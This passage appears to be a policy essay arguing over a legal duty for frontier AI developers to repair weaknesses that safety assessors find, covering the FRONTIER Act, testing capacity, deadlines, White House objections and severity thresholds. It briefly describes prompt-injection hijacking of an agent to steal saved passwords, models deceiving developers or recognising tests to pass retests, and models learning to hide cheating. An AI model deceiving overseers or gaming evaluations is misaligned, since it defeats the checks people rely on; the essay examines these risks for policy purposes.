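Large developers accept part of this case. Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, but he did not list repair (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than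 it is today.

OpenAI's position has changed. In 2023 it openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But it also told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, that voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), which summarises the comments the agency received, lists Anthropic among those who favoured mandatory adversarial testing of the models most likely to be dangerous.

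### Would developers stop cooperating?

DHS feared in 2012 that asking infrastructure owners too many questions would drive them away, and a duty to repair would require much more of AI developers. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, argue for keeping tests voluntary. They propose that developers give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. They expect developers to agree, partly because a voluntary system is most likely to keep a compulsory one "off the table". They also warn that developers will stop cooperating if they think the government leaks what it learns.

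Ball and Frazier doubt that the president can compel testing under existing law. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for this purpose in 2023, mainly lets the government direct industrial production for national defence, and its power to gather information was meant for problems such as weak supply chains. This is an argument against compulsion by executive order, but not against a new law that requires testing.

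The objection holds for a repair duty that applies only to volunteers. If two developers have the same password flaw and only one has agreed to testing, only that one has to postpone its launch, and next time it will probably refuse the test. A repair duty therefore needs compulsory testing, as in the FRONTIER Act, which obliges the largest developers to give assessors access to their records, systems and staff.

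A law can't make a developer's engineers suggest where assessors should look. UK AISI's best results in 2025 came from weekly meetings and access to unreleased prototypes, and developers would probably be less open if each finding could lead to a fine. The law could reduce this problem by exempting developers from fines for weaknesses they report themselves and repair by an agreed date. Commenters also suggested to the NTIA that auditors get answers to specific questions instead of all the underlying data, which would ease fears of leaks. Having to correct what consultants found did not stop employers in Washington State from requesting safety consultations.

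### Are there enough testers?

Opponents of required evaluations told the NTIA that there were too few agreed standards and that audits would cost too much, especially for small firms. The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is very little for the companies at issue now. Six audits at $900,000 each would cost $5.4 million over three years, or about 0.05 per cent of the $10 billion that a company must spend on AI to fall under the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules. Assessing a leading model would cost more than the audits the Chamber had in mind, but these companies could afford ten times as much.

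Staff are harder to find than money. DHS completed fewer than half of the assessments it owed on the government's most important systems, even though it was not competing with AI companies for staff. Retesting would double the work if each retest took as long as the original test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessment duty begins a year after the department licenses the first organisation that can take on a client, so several developers could have to wait for one assessor. The bill also requires GAO to report each year on whether there are enough assessors and how independent they are.

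In its proposal for federal AI policy, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) annotates, OpenAI expects AI that speeds up its own development to create problems that existing institutions "are not equipped to address". That supports building up the institutions, but a duty to repair that starts before they have staff would produce either a backlog or very superficial retests. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay for most of its measures the Act's biggest problem, but the delay would at least give the government time to hire.

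Demand for testers is growing in any case. A White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Like the deadlines in most of the state laws, this one is for starting an examination, not for making repairs.

### Weaknesses without a complete fix

OpenAI expects that nobody will fully solve prompt injection, the technique in the password example. A law requiring its complete removal would effectively ban AI agents that read web pages.

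A sensible duty would instead require the developer to reduce the risk to a stated level by any effective means. In the example, the developer could leave the agent open to hijacking but take away its access to saved passwords. The agent would be less convenient and the hijack would still work 30 times in 100, but the attacker would get no passwords.

This answer works less well for the model's own tendencies, such as deceiving its developer. There may be no single permission to remove, and a model that recognises a test may pass the retest without having changed. In such cases, a law could reasonably require only that the developer restrict where the model works and what it can do until there is better evidence. The EU's code of practice already provides for such restrictions, though it leaves the judgement to the developer.

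### Deadlines and shallow patches

A short deadline favours the repair that is quickest to finish. Suppose blocking the tester's wording takes a day, but a reworded attack still works in 24 of 100 attempts. The developer could report the finding as closed even though the danger had fallen by only a fifth. Rebuilding the agent might take three months and cut the success rate to 2 in 100, but the developer would miss a 30-day deadline. Federal agencies had the same trouble with 30-day deadlines for redesigning networks.

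The FRONTIER Act avoids this by setting deadlines for the plan and the assessor's opinion of it, but it sets no deadline for the repair itself. Congress could make the date in the plan binding once the assessor has accepted it. British bank supervisors take a similar approach to their supervised attacks. The developer could block the known attack immediately and take three months to complete the lasting repair.

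Paul Christiano's warning that penalised models may learn to hide their cheating also applies to compulsory repair. A developer in a hurry to pass a retest has a strong incentive to train against the previous tests, so the assessor would have to keep some tests private.

### Rivals and downloadable models

The White House's main objection is delay. Trump did not want a regulatory "blocker" on America's lead over China. The May draft of the June order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final order reduced the limit to 30. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". In September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed a slower pace of development, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations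 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The administration has also opposed rules that would not cause delays. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state senate's leader it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the senate.

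Industry groups object that excessive regulation is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate concerns a patchwork of state laws, so it gives little idea of what a single federal repair duty would cost.

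One reply to the White House is that it already restricts releases, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Representative Ted Lieu, who wants developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems, said in his office's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" to impose that restriction. A repair duty would replace this improvised approach with a rule specifying what the developer had to fix and when it could resume releases.

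How far a duty to repair would set companies back depends on how often it delayed a launch. If one launch in four waited three weeks for a repair, the average delay would be just over five days. That could still matter in a close race, and a rule for all American companies would not slow Chinese ones. But a rival government that found a severe weakness could exploit it, so launching five days sooner would also carry a risk.

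Downloadable models are a harder problem. Nobody can recall the copies, so a hold on release is the only strong duty that would work, and the United States can't easily impose one on a company that publishes files abroad and does no business there. Size thresholds leave another gap. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the spending threshold as a way to spare smaller innovators, but a smaller company could publish a dangerous model without hiring an assessor. The bill's emergency power would still cover that company if it had trained the model with enough computing power.

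### Who decides what is severe?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute worries that open-ended powers over model security will also let officials control other things, including content. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute objects to judgements based on secret criteria. Both concerns apply more strongly to holding a release than to requiring a written response, because an official who misjudges a finding could keep a harmless product off the market.

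The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. A provisional emergency order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the commerce secretary made a fresh finding. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

The protections are weaker on technical judgement. The secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security but can overrule that official. A technical assessment is compulsory only if the secretary has already published relevant methods, so a secretary who published none could skip the assessment. Requiring the secretary to publish methods before anyone uses the power, except in a true emergency, would address much of Londoño's complaint.

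Officials can also mistakenly clear a dangerous model. If the law kept developers liable after approval, they would have a reason to keep repairing weaknesses that the officials had missed.

### A duty limited to severe findings

Many of these objections concern the volume of findings, which would shrink if the duty covered only severe ones. If an assessor reported 40 findings and four were severe, it would have to retest only those four. Few launches would be delayed, and developers would have less reason to withhold information about minor flaws. CISA's new directive similarly reserves its three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws.

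Limiting the duty to severe findings does less to answer the other objections. Severe findings often have no complete fix, and a developer under pressure could still patch them superficially. If a severe rating means a delayed launch and a moderate one means a letter, developers will also argue hard for "moderate", and an assessor who hopes the same company will hire it again may agree. A government tester, or an assessor whom the developer doesn't choose, would be under less pressure to lower the rating.

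The threshold lawmakers set matters just as much. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, the stolen passwords in the example would probably not count, because the theft would not hurt 50 people and might never cause $1 billion in losses. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent probably would not count either. Lawmakers could cover both by setting a lower threshold for repair than for an emergency shutdown.

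A duty limited to severe findings could also miss flaws that are dangerous only in combination. The two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent looked harmless until CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, so an assessor who rated each flaw separately would have called neither severe. The duty would therefore have to cover whole attacks as well as single flaws, and let testers raise a rating later. For findings below the severity threshold, "fix or explain" would take the developer a few paragraphs each, and would give the next tester a list of open flaws to try combining.
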